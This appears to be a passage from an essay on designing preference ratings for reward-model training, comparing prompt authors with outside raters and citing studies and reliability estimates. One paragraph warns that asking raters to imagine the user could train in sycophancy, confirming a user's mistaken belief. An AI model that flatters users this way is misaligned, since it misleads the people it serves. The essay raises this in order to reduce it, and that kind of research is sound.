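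In five experiments, the researchers made one list worse, for example by using Google's results 42 to 50 in place of results 12 to 20. In all five, owners favoured the better list more consistently than outsiders did. "Better" means better by Google's own ranking, which owners had already seen for their queries and might have remembered. But in the example above, each list shared only its top result with the page owners had originally seen. A sixth experiment tested a real change to the ranking. Outsiders disliked it, while owners and the evidence from live traffic were roughly neutral.

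These queries came from people who wanted an answer. A paid chat worker who makes up a question about bread isn't trying to fix a real loaf, and so has less relevant knowledge that another rater couldn't guess. The case for having authors rate responses to their own prompts is therefore stronger for a product's users than for the prolific paid workers whose tastes a reward model can most easily learn.

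The most direct evidence for chatbots is weaker. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers held conversations of about twenty messages with a chatbot and rated how much they liked each conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions as if they were the user. The correlation between the user's score and the outsiders' average was 0.14 when the user had described an emotional experience and 0.35 when the conversation was about an assigned topic. With only about 50 conversations of each kind, the 0.14 correlation is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

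Some of the shortfall is noise in the outsiders' own ratings. If one rater's score has reliability ρ, where 1 means that raters agree perfectly and 0 that they agree only by chance, the average of n raters has reliability

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The outsiders' agreement with each other was below 0.25, so the average of three outsiders' ratings had a reliability of at most 0.5. Its expected correlation with anything else was therefore at most √0.5, or about 0.71, even if users scored their conversations with perfect consistency. The observed correlations are well below 0.71, so outsiders probably missed something, but users' inconsistency and their different ways of using a five-point scale would also lower the correlations.

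Outsiders did better when they rated qualities visible in the transcript. In the conversations about assigned topics, their ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated at 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, and their direct guesses of how much users liked it correlated no more strongly. This did not hold for the emotional conversations.

Feelings are also hard for outsiders to judge. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts and had six outsiders label each of the 729 posts. Agreement between the writers and the outsiders' majority ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, average agreement was about 0.21, and outsiders sometimes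 labeled a message neutral when its writer reported annoyance, which is often the sign that an answer has failed. In *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025), outsiders watched videos of 12 people with a robot and guessed their questionnaire answers. They were right about 23% of the time on a seven-level scale, where random guessing would give 14%.

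Averaging ratings from more outsiders makes the result more reliable, but not necessarily closer to the author's own rating. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rate eighteen qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a film. One worker's rating of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, and averaging about five workers raised it to 0.69. But ratings of satisfaction, trust, accuracy and several other qualities rose and fell together, as if each worker had based them all on one overall impression. The film seekers gave no ratings, so we don't know whether the averages matched their views.

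Training outside raters helps. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, Thomas and colleagues scored labellers by how well they predicted the preferences of the people who made the searches. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate and cost five times as much, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate and cost eight times as much. The language model GPT-4, with a prompt chosen for its performance, was 28% more accurate at a twentieth of the cost. Their table gives only relative accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the searchers' knowledge the labellers still lacked.

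### Authors don't always agree with themselves

Comparing these figures with perfect agreement makes them look worse than they should. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days, so an equally inconsistent outsider would probably not match them more often. The new raters whom de Langis and colleagues hired matched Anthropic's original workers on 59% of comparisons. If chance agreement is 50% and the realistic maximum is 68%, their result is halfway between the two. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different people and different responses.

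The ceiling depends on how strongly the person felt. People who had called one response "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). Those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%), which could easily be chance. A company that replaces authors with outsiders therefore loses little on comparisons where the author barely had a preference, and Anthropic's team discarded the weakest preferences anyway. A second answer of "about the same" apparently counted as a change of mind, so the real ceiling may be somewhat higher. Search assessors are similarly inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document for the second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

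An author can also rate consistently but by a different standard from the one the company intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each would pass a test-retest check. Some disagreement between authors and outsiders probably arises this way, and clearer instructions would remove it without requiring the author's private knowledge.

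### Asking outsiders to imagine the user

Google and the team that studied chatbot conversations both told outside raters to choose as the user would, which is an obvious way to recover the author's point of view. But the raters have only the text to judge from. They may already read lower case as a sign of hurry, and this instruction asks them to make such guesses. Suppose a pool of raters picks the longer response 60% of the time on every kind of prompt when they judge by their own taste. Asked to imagine the user, they might pick it 45% of the time on lower-case prompts and 65% on the rest. A reward model trained on these choices would then score longer responses 0.2 points below shorter ones on lower-case prompts and 0.6 points above them elsewhere. Random assignment does not remove this gap, because it cannot remove a habit that all raters share.

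This is still a milder problem than own-prompt rating. Outsiders can only apply their beliefs about people who write a certain way, so Ines's quirks don't reach the labels unless raters can guess them from her text. Opinions are the exception, because authors often state them outright. A rater who prefers to see a myth corrected may still decide that a user who believes it would rather hear it confirmed. The instruction could therefore bring back the sycophancy that separate rating should reduce.

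Some evidence suggests that readers draw on more than the words. Li and colleagues gave each post to three outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race and to three who differed on at least two of these. The raters who shared all three traits did slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.32 against 0.28. Their advantage presumably came from knowing how people like themselves express things, which helps only with authors who resemble them.

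Knowing more about a person can also mislead a rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%, and the rest were ties. Language models judging with the same facts chose the personalized answer much more often, and they predicted people's choices about as accurately as always guessing the more common choice would. Human raters who try hard to imagine a user might make the same mistake.

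### If an assistant should suit each person

The objection from personalization is that a good assistant should learn what Ines likes. Two answers can be about equally good in general while one suits a particular person much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used lists of what individual users wanted from an answer to generate 2,830 pairs of responses, one meeting the user's criteria and one avoiding them. Annotators scored both kinds above 4 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the second kind about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. Without the user's profile, the best reward model picked the right response at most 76% of the time.

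*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split when language models played the users. On the same coding prompts, one of two assistants won 3% of comparisons when the model judged as a beginner and 91% when it judged as an advanced programmer. Real people probably differ less than a model's idea of a beginner and an expert. Knowing the rater has so far improved predictions of real choices only slightly, but the objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

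Adapting to Ines as a user is different from learning from her as a rater. When she uses the finished assistant, it should adapt to her, ideally because she has said what she wants or it remembers earlier conversations. When she is one of twenty paid raters, the policy can learn to give strangers who happen to write like her the answers she prefers, even though they never expressed that preference and nobody asked them about it.

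Whether a link between style and taste is worth learning depends on the number of authors. Suppose writing in lower case has nothing to do with length preference. If three of twenty workers write that way, their average preference can be several points off by chance, as with a small pool of specialists, and the reward model will learn that accidental average quite precisely from thousands of comparisons. If 225 of 1,500 authors write that way, the chance error is typically under 1 point, so a link that still appears probably reflects something real about people who write in lower case.

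A model can also learn what people want from many authors' ratings without learning who those authors are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a simple model trained on some participants' choices predicted other participants' strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. The gain can't have come from recognizing individuals, because nobody in the test set had contributed training data.

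Ghafouri and colleagues add a condition for both sides, that developers should check whether individuals have stable preferences before fitting a model to them. If someone reverses a slight preference three days later, the assistant has little to adapt to.

### Compromises

A company can keep some of the author's knowledge in several ways, and each lets back in a different amount of the author's taste.

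| Design | What it recovers | How the author's taste can return | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author writes a note and others rate | What the author meant | Notes that ask for a favourite style | The author's time on each prompt |
| Authors rate a small share, which stays out of training | How well outsiders stand in for authors | Only on average, through the choice of outsiders | A few thousand ratings |
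| Both rate the same comparisons | Where authors and outsiders differ, and why | Through authors' labels, if the company trains on them | A second rating per comparison |

A note such as "I mean the basket, not my hands" would have let Dragan choose correctly. Outsiders can use such information. The annotators in *Personalized RewardBench* used written criteria to separate the two kinds of response, though that dataset exaggerates the difference on purpose. Notes help language models less than one might expect. When Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4 a paragraph explaining which documents would answer a query, its agreement with expert labels rose by 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They suggest that the model's background knowledge already covered much of the paragraph's content.

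Notes can also undo the effect of the lottery. If half of Ines's notes say "keep it short", and raters then pick the longer response only 10% of the time, the longer response wins 35% of comparisons on her prompts. It would win 30% if she rated her own prompts, and 60% with random raters and no notes. The reward model isn't given the notes, so it can learn to associate the preference for shorter responses with Ines's way of writing. The company should therefore limit notes to what the request means and have authors write them before seeing any responses. Authors who want a short answer should say so in the prompt, so that the reward model and the policy can both link the preference for short answers to the user's request.

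Bing uses about 2.5 million pairs of search results, labelled by the people who made the searches, to check labellers and instructions and choose among them. A chatbot company would need far fewer, about 2,000 author-rated comparisons for each set of rater instructions, to tell apart two sets whose agreement with authors differs by three points. Differences of that size are worth finding because even authors repeat their own choices only about 68% of the time. Choosing the instructions that lead raters to agree most with authors brings in the authors' average taste, but it doesn't link any one author's taste to that author's prompts.

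Mixing a small share of authors' ratings into the training data achieves less, because it dilutes what their choices show about the meaning of ambiguous prompts as much as it dilutes their tastes.

Having both the author and other people rate costs the most, but it is the only design that can separate what an author knows from what an author likes. It works best if authors also rate other people's prompts without being reminded which are their own, as at Google. Suppose the pool picks the longer response 60% of the time, while Ines picks it 30% of the time on other people's prompts and 25% on her own. Most of her difference from the pool is taste, because it also appears on prompts she didn't write. Only the extra 5 points can come from knowing what she meant, and some of that may be a wish to see her own opinion confirmed. About 1,000 ratings of each kind would be enough to detect a 5-point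 difference. If the extra differences occur mostly on ambiguous prompts, the company can ask authors to clarify those prompts and still assign raters by lottery.
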